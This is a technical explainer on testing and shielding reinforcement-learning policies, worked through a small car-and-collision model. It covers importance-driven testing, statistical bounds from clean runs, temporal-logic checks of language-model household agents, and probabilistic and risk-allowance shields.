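Building the chain takes one query for each state the agent can reach from a given start. Pranger and colleagues want a verdict for every state in the model, and they try to get it without querying the policy everywhere. Their method, *importance-driven testing*, keeps two estimates for each state. The *optimistic* estimate is the highest probability of staying safe that is still possible given the choices observed so far, and the *pessimistic* estimate is the lowest. Before the first query, these are the best and worst values over all policies:

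| State | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| far | 0.92 | 0.9877 |
| near | 0.8 | 0.9383 |

A state is safe if its pessimistic estimate reaches the threshold, because even the worst choices in the unexplored states cannot bring the policy below it. A state is a failure state if its optimistic estimate is below the threshold. With δ = 0.95, the state far is undecided, but the state near is a failure state from the start because no policy is safe enough there.

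Next, the method ranks the states by how much a single choice can affect safety. For each action, it computes the probability of staying safe if the agent takes that action now and the safest actions afterwards. The rank of a state is the difference between the probabilities for its best and worst actions. In near, "brake" gives 0.9383 and "keep" gives 0.8, so the rank is 0.138. In far, "slow" gives 0.9877 and "fast" gives 0.9753, so the rank is 0.012. Near therefore comes first, and although its own verdict is already settled, the verdict for far depends on what the car does in near.

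The method now queries the policy in state near. If the car brakes, the method deletes "keep" from the MDP and recomputes the estimates. The worst remaining policy is fast+brake, so the pessimistic estimate for state far rises from 0.92 to 0.9677. This is above 0.95, so one query is enough to show that far is safe, whether the car drives slowly or fast there.

If the car keeps its speed in near, the optimistic estimate for far falls to 0.96 and the pessimistic one stays at 0.92, so the verdict is still open. The rank of far rises from 0.012 to 0.04, because driving fast is more dangerous for a car that won't brake. Pranger and colleagues describe the same effect on a larger scale. A bad decision in one state makes the states that lead to it more important, so the queries spread outwards from a hazard until they cover the region where the policy is unsafe.

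The ranking puts the most consequential decision first, but starting there is not always the quickest way to reach a verdict. The table compares the two possible first queries for two thresholds.

| First query | Action returned | Range for far | Verdict at 0.95 | Verdict at 0.965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | brake | 0.9677 to 0.9877 | safe | safe |
| near | keep | 0.92 to 0.96 | undecided | failure |
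| far | slow | 0.96 to 0.9877 | safe | undecided |
| far | fast | 0.92 to 0.9677 | undecided | undecided |

With a threshold of 0.965, querying near is enough to decide whether the agent meets the specification, whatever the car does, but querying far alone is never enough. With a threshold of 0.95, two of the four policies need a second query whether we start with near or far. For slow+keep, starting with far would have been quicker.

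The method stops when the two estimates differ by less than a tolerance in every state. Pranger and colleagues used 0.05 in their experiments. On the car model, this tolerance would end the test after a single query even if the car keeps its speed in the near state, because the estimates for the far state would then be only 0.04 apart. The far state would remain undecided at a threshold of 0.95. A smaller tolerance avoids this but requires more queries.

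### Lava, drones and skiing

The first 2024 experiment uses the lava grid, with a threshold of 1. The model has 196 states, one for each combination of position and direction. The method classified every state after querying the policy 33 times, finding 145 safe and 51 failing. When Pranger and colleagues chose states at random, they had to query almost all of them. This policy had always started from the same place during training. A second policy, trained from random starting states, was safe wherever safety was possible.

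The second experiment used navigation policies for a drone in wind, which another team had designed to be safe. The model has 25,517 states, and the threshold is 0.95. At the three lowest noise levels, the policies were safe in every state where safety was possible. At the two highest, the method found 15 and 775 states from which the drone fell short of the threshold although a safer choice existed. Random testing with 50,000 queries also found many failures at these noise levels, but unlike the optimistic estimate from the original MDP, a failed test run does not show whether the drone could have avoided the accident.

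The number of queries is a doubtful measure of the work saved. In the drone experiment, one complete test took about 270 seconds, and the queries took 0.02 seconds of that. The estimates took 74 seconds, since the method recomputes them after every batch of queries. With a network this fast, one could query all 25,517 states and solve the resulting chain once, which would give the exact probability for each state. The ranking is more valuable when each query takes a lot of work, such as when someone has to set up a situation and run the real agent in it. A developer can also use the ranking to see which decisions deserve attention.

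The method also needs the whole MDP, because the estimates cover every action the policy might take, whereas COOL-MC needs only the part that the policy reaches. Building the chain is therefore more practical for a policy that stays within a small part of a huge model, as the platelet policy does.

For the Atari game *Skiing*, with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues gave up the full guarantee. They grouped similar important states into clusters and tested a fifth of the states in each by running the agent from there. If any of these runs ended in a collision, the whole cluster counted as unsafe; otherwise it counted as safe. With clusters of 25 states on average, this cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. A cluster that counts as safe may still contain an untested state from which the skier hits a tree. Safe states are also counted as unsafe when they share a cluster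 with a state that fails its test, and this happens more often in larger clusters.

### The field in 2026

Most work on verifying trained policies checks single decisions rather than whole runs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes *step-wise* from *multi-step* methods. A step-wise method analyses the network's weights to determine whether it can pick an unsafe action anywhere in a given region of inputs. One might prove, for instance, that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never drives forward, even if its distance sensor is slightly off. This requires no model of the environment and works for continuous inputs. The survey describes step-wise tools as the most mature, and only three of the methods in its overview table analyse whole runs. The survey does not discuss COOL-MC or importance-driven testing.

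Showing that an agent has a step-wise property, such as "the car always brakes when near", cannot replace finding its probability of a collision. Slow+brake and fast+brake both have this property, but fast+brake collides more than twice as often.

The survey also covers methods that map the region of inputs for which a network picks an unsafe action. Like importance-driven testing, these methods show where a policy fails, but only for a single decision. On one aircraft benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one covered 90.5 per cent of the region in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06 per cent.

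Marzari and colleagues report that methods that reason about whole runs still have no standard benchmarks, and that state-space growth remains their main obstacle. They list policies with memory, teams of agents, rare events over long horizons and inaccurate models among the unsolved problems. Without standard benchmarks, the 33 queries of 2024 are hard to compare with anything newer.

### What clean runs can establish

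Many agents operate in environments for which there is no usable MDP, but a tester can still count violations in simulated runs, as in statistical model checking. This method requires only a simulator and works for policies that use memory or randomness. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states. However, it is hard to prove that the risk of a violation is small.

Suppose a policy violates the requirement with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a violation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such runs, the upper limit for p at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes this probability 0.05, since for any higher p, n runs would all avoid a violation less than one time in twenty. The limit is close to 3/n.

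The 10,000 collision-free simulations in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* are, by themselves, only enough to bound the collision risk at about 0.0003, three times the permitted 0.0001. Bounding it at 0.0001 would take about 30,000 runs with no collisions, or about 47,000 with one.

To pass such a test reliably, an agent has to be far safer than required. An agent whose risk is exactly 0.0001 per run has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 runs without a collision. With a tenth of that risk, it still fails about one time in four.

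Sampling is much better at detecting a policy that is clearly too dangerous. In the same driving experiments, agents trained only with rewards and collision penalties collided in 0.2 to 0.96 per cent of runs. That is 20 to 96 collisions in 10,000 runs, enough to show clearly that they miss a threshold of 0.9999.

The number of runs needed also grows quickly as the true risk approaches the permitted risk. In the running example, slow+brake avoids a collision with probability 0.98765, just above a threshold of 0.9875. A tester would need about 1.4 million trips to expect the upper limit on the risk to fall below the permitted 0.0125, whereas Storm can check the threshold by solving the two equations from the first section.

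The tester also can't count a run as free of violations until it ends. The car's trips end on their own, but a vehicle that patrols a warehouse indefinitely has no final step, so the tester has to choose when to cut its runs off. The result then applies only to runs of that length and to the states in which they began.

### CTL on a handful of runs

Language models that control household robots are an extreme case of an agent without an MDP. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, test such agents in simulated homes. They rule out PRISM and Storm because a realistic home has far too many states, because what a camera sees is hard to encode in symbols, and because nobody can state the probabilities with which a language model picks its next action. They still write the safety rules in temporal logic. One rule forbids running the microwave with metal inside:

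AG ¬(microwave_on ∧ metal_inside).

SENTINEL checks an agent at three levels. At the first level, a language model translates a safety rule from English into LTL, and a program tests whether the result is logically equivalent to a formula that experts prepared. In the July 2026 revision, GPT-5.5 got 71 per cent of the formulas right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 76 per cent. At the second, the agent writes a plan, and the program checks it against the LTL rules before the agent carries it out.

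At the third level, the agent carries out the task five times in the simulator. The runs differ because a language model may choose different actions in the same situation. Zhan and colleagues merge them into a tree, in which runs that begin the same way share a path until they diverge. They then put an A in front of each safety rule and check the resulting CTL formula on the tree. If the formula is false, the program returns the state or path that violates it.

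For a rule such as the one about the microwave, checking the tree gives the same result as checking the five runs one by one, but it is faster because the program checks shared beginnings only once. Rules with "eventually" change their meaning slightly when checked on a tree of finished runs. "If the stove is on, it must eventually be off" is a liveness requirement, which no finite run can refute. On the tree, it can only mean that the stove must be off before the run ends.

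GPT-5.5 had the best results of the text-only models at the third level. It kept all the rules in 67 per cent of its runs, and in 52 per cent it also completed the task. About 90 per cent of its plans had been safe. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop to how agents carry out their plans. For example, an agent may send the robot to coordinates that take it along an unsafe path. But they tested the plans in one simulator and the runs in another, with different tasks, so part of the drop may have other causes.

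The formulas helped correct agents. Zhan and colleagues gave one agent the violations found by the CTL check and another the comments of a language model acting as a judge. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points with the CTL check and by 5.2 with the judge. The judge had missed nearly 83 per cent of the unsafe runs, either by calling them safe or by objecting to the wrong part. In one task with a spoon left in the microwave, the agent with CTL feedback took it out on the second attempt, while the agent with the judge's feedback left it there on all three attempts.

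A violation on the tree is a real violation, at least in the simulator. A pass is much weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because AG covers every path the policy can produce in the car model but only five paths in SENTINEL. An agent that breaks a rule in one run out of five passes about a third of the time. Fast+keep, the most dangerous policy in the running example, would pass two times out of three. The calculation for clean runs gives an upper bound of 45 per cent on the risk after five such runs.

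Even this limit assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent stays the same. Zhan and colleagues point out that language-model agents do not meet this condition, because their behaviour varies with the prompt, the sampling settings and the model version the provider is running. They therefore claim no formal guarantee and describe SENTINEL as a way of detecting violations.

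## Blocking actions whose risk is too high

A learning agent tries out actions to see what happens, and some of them are dangerous. Testing the finished policy cannot prevent accidents during training. A *shield* is a component between the agent and its environment that blocks any action whose risk is too high. It uses the same model and formula as the tests but evaluates individual actions, so it works with any policy, including one that is still changing.

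### The risk of one action

The risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action now and makes the safest choices afterwards. Write r(s) for the lowest probability of a violation from state s over all policies. The risk of taking action a in s is then

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × r(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Value iteration provides r. If the horizon is h steps, r covers the h − 1 steps that remain after the action.

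In the car model, r is 0.0123 in far and 0.0617 in near. "Fast" leads from far to near with probability 0.4 and otherwise to arrived, so its risk is 0.4 × 0.0617 = 0.0247. The assumption about later choices is optimistic, but the shield could enforce it by permitting only the safest actions from then on.

An *absolute* shield permits an action if its risk is at most a fixed limit ε. A *relative* shield compares the action with the safest one in the same state, and permits it if

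κ × risk(s, a) ≤ r(s),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. This is the rule in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, which uses the letter δ for κ. With κ = 1 only the safest actions remain, with κ = 0.5 an action may have up to twice the lowest risk, and with κ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

| State | Action | Risk | Within the absolute limit if | Within the relative limit if |
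|---|---|---|---|---|
| far | slow | 0.0123 | ε ≥ 0.0123 | always |
| far | fast | 0.0247 | ε ≥ 0.0247 | κ ≤ 0.5 |
| near | brake | 0.0617 | ε ≥ 0.0617 | always |
| near | keep | 0.2 | ε ≥ 0.2 | κ ≤ 0.308 |

With ε = 0.1 or κ = 0.5, the car may choose its speed in far but must brake in near. With ε = 0.02, it must also drive slowly in far.

The relative rule always leaves at least one action, which is useful when every action carries a large risk, but it ignores how large the risks are. With κ = 0.5, it blocks an action with a risk of one in 100,000 if another has a risk of one in a million, yet it permits a risk of 0.8 if the lowest is 0.4. If some action has no risk, the rule blocks every action that has any, for every κ above 0. Suppose the car can wait in far forever, as in the variant from the section on computing probabilities. "Wait" then has risk 0, so the relative shield blocks "slow"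 and "fast", and the car never sets off. An absolute limit of 0.01 would permit "slow", which has a risk of 0.005 in this variant.

If a shield never blocks the safest action, it doesn't change the lowest risk in each state. The risks therefore don't have to be recomputed after each blocked action, and a program can compute the shield for many states in parallel. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* suggests lowering the limit κ during training when the agent stops making progress and restoring it once progress resumes.

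### When every action exceeds the limit

An absolute limit may leave a state with no permitted action. Rieder and colleagues sort the states accordingly. In a *safe* state, every action has a risk of at most ε. In a *critical* state, some actions do and others don't. In a *dangerous* state, all actions exceed ε, although no violation has happened yet. In an *unsafe* state, the violation has already happened. Collision is always unsafe and arrived is always safe, but the other two states depend on ε:

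| ε | far | near |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | dangerous | dangerous |
| 0.02 | critical | dangerous |
| 0.03 | safe | dangerous |
| 0.1 | safe | critical |
| 0.25 | safe | safe |

These categories describe the available actions, whereas the safe and failure states in importance-driven testing describe what a particular policy achieves.

A shield needs a fallback for dangerous states. Rieder and colleagues permit only the lowest-risk action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also mentions a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, which is simpler but not necessarily the safest in every state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose shields use a model learned from data, permits all actions whose risk is close enough to the lowest.

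Lowering ε doesn't always make the agent safer. If the owner lowers it from 0.1 to 0.03, the state "near" changes from critical to dangerous, but the shield permits only "brake" in both cases. The risk of braking is still 0.0617, about twice the new limit.

### Offering actions or replacing them

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. This requires a learning algorithm that can accept such a list, and several common ones have versions that do. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if its risk is too high. It works with any learning algorithm, but the agent may credit the reward to the wrong action, such as crediting "keep" with the result of braking when it picked "keep" and the shield braked instead. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends assigning the reward to the action that the shield carried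 out.

### Early results in Pac-Man

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* tested relative shields in the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch it. The shield assessed risk over the next 10 steps, using a model of how the ghosts move that a program had learned from their behavior in smaller mazes. Leaving out the dots, which don't affect safety, reduced the model for the classic maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹².

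The learner was simple and observed only the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was close. The table gives its results over 300 training games.

| Ghosts | Maze | Time to compute the shield | Win rate without and with shield | Average score without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 7 | 584 s | 0.04, 0.84 | −360, 535 |
| 2 | 17 × 6 | 1,072 s | 0.04, 0.40 | −196, 254 |
| 3 | 17 × 10 | 3,681 s | 0.01, 0.07 | −221, −41 |
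| 4 | 27 × 25 | 19,941 s | 0.00, 0.00 | −129, 340 |

With four ghosts, the shield raised the score by 469 points but not the win rate. A game ends when the player collects every dot or is caught by a ghost, so a win rate of 0 means that practically every shielded game still ended in a violation. The shield only postponed the violation, which gave the player time to collect more dots. The mazes also grew with the number of ghosts, so the table doesn't show how much of the decline is due to the ghosts alone.

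The short horizon is one reason for the failures. A trap that closes after 15 steps doesn't count towards a 10-step risk, and by the time it is within 10 steps of closing, every move may be bad.

Another reason may be how the shield combines the risks from different ghosts. To save time, the program computes the risk from each ghost separately, assuming the agent makes the moves that best avoid that ghost, and then combines the results. But the best escape from one ghost may lead to another, so the combined estimate can be too low when several ghosts are closing in.

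In a second experiment, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting other forklifts. The shield acted only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The share of successful runs rose from 0.16 without a shield to 0.31 with two shielded crossings and 0.71 with eight. Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference.

### Explaining a blocked action

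A shield is usually a large table that lists the permitted actions for each state. The table doesn't explain why an action is missing, such as why the car may not keep its speed. Rieder and colleagues therefore explain the shield at three levels. The first is a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about features such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, which classifies the current state as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. If the state is critical or dangerous, a second decision tree determines which actions the shield permits there. The third level shows the most probable paths from a blocked action to a violation, with just enough paths for their joint probability to exceed ε.

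In their frozen lake, the shield blocks a move north at one position, and the explanation shows paths into a hole with a joint probability of 0.08, above the limit of 0.075. A counterexample to a probability bound provides the same kind of evidence, but for a whole policy instead of one action.

The third level can slightly overstate the risk because Rieder and colleagues define it so that the agent takes the blocked action every time it returns to the state, not just once. Suppose the limit for the car is 0.02, so the shield blocks "fast" in far. The path far, near, collision has probability 0.02, which equals the limit but doesn't exceed it. The next path returns to far before the collision, and its probability is 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0076 if the car drives fast there again. Together the two paths have probability 0.0276, more than the action's risk of 0.0247. If the car drove slowly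 after returning, the second path would have probability 0.0019, and the total of 0.0219 would still justify the block.

The highway task shows how much smaller the trees are than the shield. With ε = 0, a car has to keep its distance from other vehicles on two or three lanes, at a fixed or variable speed.

| Lanes and speed | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first-level tree | Average nodes in a second-level tree |
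|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, fixed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2, variable | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| 3, fixed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 3, variable | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Most of the reduction in size comes from using a decision tree. Splitting the tree into levels helps only when the speed varies. With three lanes and variable speed, a user needs a first-level tree of 57 nodes and a second-level tree of about 45, instead of a single tree of 555. With fixed speed, the two levels together are slightly larger than the single tree. Rieder and colleagues use only the number of nodes to measure how understandable an explanation is, and leave a user study for later. A tree of 57 nodes may still be too large for someone who has to react quickly.

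### Computing the shield along the way

For a large model, computing the risk of every action in advance can take hours, and most of the results concern states the agent never visits. *Online shielding* computes the risks during the run, only for states the agent could reach soon. While a robot drives down a corridor, for instance, the shield computes which turns are safe at the next crossing. The method needs time between decisions, and the agent needs a safe way to wait if the computation isn't finished.

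In a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, all computations for such a shield took less than a second when checking up to 17 steps ahead. At 20 steps the slowest took about 3 seconds, and close to 30 steps the average was over 10 seconds. A simple learning agent with a 15-step shield won 96 of 100 games after training, while one that trained and played without a shield won 54.

The same experiments showed that the shield should stay on after training. When agents played without a shield, those that had trained with one crashed more often in most cases than those that had trained without one. An agent that never crashes in training is never penalized for crashing, so it has no reason to learn to avoid it. Deducting 100 points for each blocked action clearly reduced the crashes of a cautious agent that had trained under a strict limit. With the same deduction, an agent rewarded for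 cutting off its opponent still crashed more often than it did after training without a shield.

### Shields with current tools

TempestPy, the Python library described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, reduces most of this work to a few lines of code. The user supplies a model in the PRISM language, a query such as `Pmin=? [F<=15 "unsafe"]`, and a limit such as 0.05. TempestPy computes the risk of every action once, before training, and then gives the learning algorithm the list of permitted actions at each step. The user usually also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. The limit on risk, called ε here, is δ in the paper.

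In one demonstration, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south. With risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and seldom fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training. In the other demonstration, an opponent patrols the grid, and the shield accounts for anything the opponent might do, with a risk limit of 0. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal without getting caught, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent. The results are averages over five runs on small grids, so they show that the tool works but not how well it would work on larger problems.

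The choice of ε also affects what the agent learns. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares three values of ε, over a horizon of 20 steps, for a delivery drone that the wind blows off course with a probability of 0.05. With ε = 0, the drone learned to fly around the buildings. With 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between them but kept slightly further from the walls than a drone without a shield. Lower values led to fewer collisions, but the drone learned faster and earned higher rewards with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 than with ε = 0 or no shield.

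### Permitted actions can add up to too much risk

Suppose the owner accepts a collision probability of at most 0.03 per trip and so sets ε = 0.03. In far, the shield permits both speeds. In near, both actions exceed the limit, so the shield falls back on "brake". The shield never blocks an action of a car that follows fast+brake, yet the car collides with probability 0.0323.

The shield computes a risk of 0.0247 for "fast", assuming that the car will drive slowly if it ever returns to far. When the car does return, the shield uses the same calculation, and the car drives fast again. A relative shield has the same problem. With κ = 0.5, it permits only actions whose risk is at most twice the lowest in that state, but the risk of fast+brake from far is 2.6 times the lowest.

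The excess can be far larger than this. Suppose an agent can either park, which ends the trip safely, or make a move that causes a crash with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves it where it was. Parking is the safest choice after the move, so the move has a risk of 0.01, and a shield with ε = 0.01 permits it every time. After 100 moves, an agent that never parks has crashed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The relative shield would prevent this, but only by forbidding every move, since parking has risk 0.

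As long as the agent never enters a dangerous state, the probability of a violation within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, because the probability that an action causes a violation in the very next step is never higher than the action's risk. With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.63 over 100 steps, so it is of little use for long runs unless ε is tiny. The bound no longer holds once the agent enters a dangerous state, where the fallback action may have a risk above ε.

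Researchers who work on shields have pointed this out. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, a series of bad choices may still violate the requirement with high probability. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a four-state example in which the probability of staying safe can be arbitrarily small, however strict the threshold for each decision. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) conclude that relative shields and their variants guarantee no safety at all. In their example, an agent takes two actions that each have 1.9 times the lowest risk in their state, and reaches a bad state with probability 0.271 although the limit is 0.1.

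*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains why one might accept this weakness. In its thought experiment, an agent has four steps and must keep the probability of a safety violation to at most 0.1, which it can do by taking a risky action B no more than once. A shield could permit B whenever the requirement can still be met from the current state onwards, permit it only if the agent hasn't used it before, or never permit it. The article chooses the first option and concedes that an agent may then take B at every step and fail the requirement. It argues against the second option, which needs a risk budget for the run, on the grounds that such rules are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they restrict an agent because of dangers it has already survived. A passenger who boards the car halfway through the trip might agree, because only the remaining risk affects them,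 but the owner's requirement also counts the risks taken earlier in the trip.

The problem disappears if ε is 0. An action with risk 0 leads only to states in which another action with risk 0 is available, so an agent that starts in a state with a risk-0 action and takes only permitted actions never violates the requirement. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes its shields for games against an opponent as provably enforcing the specified threshold. Over a whole run, this holds for the demonstration with the patrolling opponent, where the threshold is 0, but it may not hold for a positive threshold.

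### Assuming the worst about later choices

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* also describes a stricter shield, which computes the risk of an action as if the agent made the most dangerous choices afterwards. If this worst-case risk is within the limit, the agent's later choices can't raise the action's risk above it.

In the car model, the most dangerous policy is fast+keep, with a collision probability of 0.08 from far and 0.2 from near. The worst-case risk of "slow" is therefore 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.06, about five times its ordinary risk.

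| State | Action | Risk with the safest later choices | Risk with the most dangerous later choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| far | slow | 0.0123 | 0.06 |
| far | fast | 0.0247 | 0.08 |
| near | brake | 0.0617 | 0.126 |
| near | keep | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With a limit of 0.03, the strict shield permits no action even at the start of the trip, although slow+brake would easily meet that limit. With a limit of 0.1, the car may set off at either speed, but it has no permitted action once it comes near another vehicle. The shield permits at least one action in every state only if the limit is 0.126 or more.

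With a limit of 0.126, the shield permits both speeds in far but only "brake" in near. The most dangerous policy it allows is fast+brake, which has a collision probability of 0.0323 from far and 0.0806 from near, both well below the limit. The worst-case risks overestimate the risk under the shield because they include the possibility that the car later keeps its speed in near, which the shield prevents.

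## Keeping a whole run within the permitted risk

A limit on single actions lets small risks add up, and a limit that assumes the worst later choices may forbid the trip. The owner instead needs the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy P≥δ[G ¬collision] from the start of the run. In the running example, suppose δ is 0.97, so the permitted risk is 0.03, and the reward favours short trips. Of the four policies that use neither memory nor randomness, only slow+brake meets this requirement. Its trips average 2.72 steps, and its collision probability of 0.0123 leaves more than half of the permitted risk unused.

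### Using up the risk with a coin

The car could use the rest of the permitted risk by tossing a weighted coin before each trip to choose between two policies. If it follows fast+keep on 26 per cent of trips and slow+brake on the others, its collision probability is 0.03, up to rounding, and the average trip falls to 2.37 steps. Combining slow+brake with fast+brake works better, because the car can follow fast+brake on 89 per cent of trips for the same total risk, and the average falls to 2.31 steps.

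Linear programming finds the best mixture directly. The unknowns are the average numbers of times per trip that the car takes each action, written x(slow), x(fast), x(brake) and x(keep). The program minimises their sum, which is the average length of a trip, subject to

x(slow) + x(fast) = 1 + 0.5 × x(slow) + 0.95 × x(brake)

x(brake) + x(keep) = 0.1 × x(slow) + 0.4 × x(fast)

0.05 × x(brake) + 0.2 × x(keep) ≤ 0.03

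and no unknown may be negative. The two equations require the car to act in far and in near as often as it enters them, where the 1 stands for the start of the trip. The inequality limits the collision probability. The solution is 0.28 for "slow", 1.43 for "fast", 0.6 for "brake" and 0 for "keep", which add up to 2.31.

The car acts in far 1.71 times per trip on average and chooses "fast" 1.43 of those times, so its policy should be to choose "fast" with probability 0.84 whenever it is in far and always brake in near. Every trip then starts with the same risk of 0.03, whereas tossing a coin before each trip to select the policy would give some passengers a more dangerous one than others.

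A collision penalty can't reliably produce this policy. With a loss of 1 point per step, the best policy switches from fast+brake to slow+brake at a penalty of about 23 points. A mixture of the two is best only at that exact switching point, where both policies and all their mixtures are equally good, whatever their risk.

### When timing matters

Choosing actions at random is enough here, without memory, because a step saved late in the trip counts as much as one saved early. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues study a problem that discounts the reward but not the risk, and there the best policy may also need memory.

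Suppose the agent loses 0.9ᵗ points at step t, starting from t = 0. The coin-tossing policy from the linear program loses 2.005 points on average. Another policy counts each step in the state far as a visit. It drives fast on the first two visits, drives fast with probability 0.35 on the third, and drives slowly after that. Like the coin-tossing policy, it always brakes, collides with probability 0.03 and takes 2.31 steps on average. But it loses only 1.989 points on average, because it takes its risks early, when saving a step saves more points. A policy without memory can't do this, since it has to treat the first and third visits alike.

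Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider linear programming too slow for large models. Their alternative needs only the part of the model that affects safety, and leaves the reward to an ordinary learning algorithm.

### An allowance for the rest of the run

They give the agent a number to carry along, a *risk allowance*, which is the highest probability of a violation that it may still incur from the current state. They call it a "safety level", though a higher level means more permitted risk. At the start, the allowance is the permitted risk for the whole run. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses an allowance for every possible next state. The shield permits the choice if it meets two conditions:

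- The average of the next allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is no higher than the present allowance.
- No next allowance is below the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from that state.

Suppose the car starts in far with an allowance of 0.03 and wants to drive fast. It arrives with probability 0.6, which needs no allowance, and reaches near with probability 0.4. It can therefore enter near with an allowance of 0.03/0.4 = 0.075, which is above the lowest achievable risk there, 0.0617. In near, "keep" would need an allowance of 0.2, so the car has to brake. Braking fails with probability 0.05, and the resulting collision has risk 1, so this case uses 0.05 of the 0.075. The remaining 0.025 is available for the case where braking works. That case has probability 0.95, so the car returns to far with an allowance of 0.025/0.95 = 0.0263.

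| State | Allowance | Actions the car may choose outright |
|---|---|---|
| far, first visit | 0.03 | slow, fast |
| near | 0.075 | brake |
| far, second visit | 0.0263 | slow, fast |
| near | 0.0658 | brake |
| far, third visit | 0.0166 | slow |

"Fast" needs an allowance of at least 0.0247, so the shield blocks it on the third visit. A car that drives fast twice and slowly from then on collides with probability 0.0294 and averages 2.32 steps, close to the optimum of 2.31, without choosing actions at random.

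It can use the small remainder by randomising. On the third visit, choosing "fast" with probability 0.35 and "slow" otherwise needs an average allowance of exactly 0.0166. This is why the shield works with probability distributions over actions, and it never has to mix more than two actions at a time.

The allowance can also increase again. If the car drives slowly on the third visit and stays in far, its allowance can rise to 0.0209, and after another such step to 0.0294, which is enough to drive fast again. This doesn't raise the total risk, because the extra allowance comes from the runs in which the car has arrived by then and no longer needs any.

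The same rule limits the agent in the previous section, which could either park or repeat a move with a 0.01 probability of crashing. If the allowance is 0.01, one move uses all of it, and the agent must park next.

### Why the allowance bounds the risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent restricted in this way violates the requirement with probability at most p, the initial allowance. They show by induction that the allowance bounds the risk over any number of steps. With no steps left, the bound holds because the risk is 0 in a safe state and the allowance must be 1 in an unsafe state. If the bound holds for n steps, the risk over n + 1 steps is an average of n-step risks in the next states. Each of these risks is at most the allowance in that state, and those allowances average to at most the present one. Since the bound holds for every n, it also holds for an infinite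 horizon.

This argument holds whichever permitted choices the agent makes, so it covers an agent that is still learning. However, the limit applies to each run separately, and training takes many runs. In one of the paper's experiments, the agent is allowed a probability of at most 0.05 of hitting a bomb in a run of at most 100 steps, and it trains for 25,000 steps. That makes at least 250 runs, and an agent that used its full allowance in all of them would hit at least 12 bombs on average.

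The shield also needs the lowest achievable risk from each state, and an estimate that is too low can let the car exceed its permitted risk. Suppose value iteration stopped after one pass and gave estimates of 0.05 in near and 0 in far. With an allowance of 0.02 at the start, the car could drive fast and enter near with an allowance of 0.05, all of which braking would use. It would then return to far with an allowance of 0, which no policy can meet. Even if it made the safest choices from then on, its total risk would be 0.0247, above the permitted 0.02.

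Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use upper bounds, which interval iteration provides. They also require that one more pass does not raise any bound, which guarantees that the agent always has a permitted choice. If the bounds are exact, the best policy in the model with allowances is the best policy that satisfies the requirement. If they are slightly too high, the agent may lose some reward. This loss tends to 0 as the bounds become more accurate, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit (*Slater's condition*). Without this condition, even a tiny overestimate can make the problem look unsolvable, as it would if the limit equalled slow+brake's own collision probability.

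### Results on small games and a larger one

The 2025 experiments used *PPO*, a common learning algorithm that improves a neural network in small steps. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained it with and without their shield on these tasks:

| Task | States used for safety | Permitted risk | Longest run | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, small | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
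| Colour bomb, large | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Bridge, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man, one ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the agent fills a data buffer quickly or slowly and may use the quick setting in at most half of the steps. In the colour bomb grids, it must reach a coloured zone without hitting a bomb, and in the bridge grids it must reach the far side without slipping into lava. The Pac-Man shield ignores the coins, which affect the reward but not the danger.

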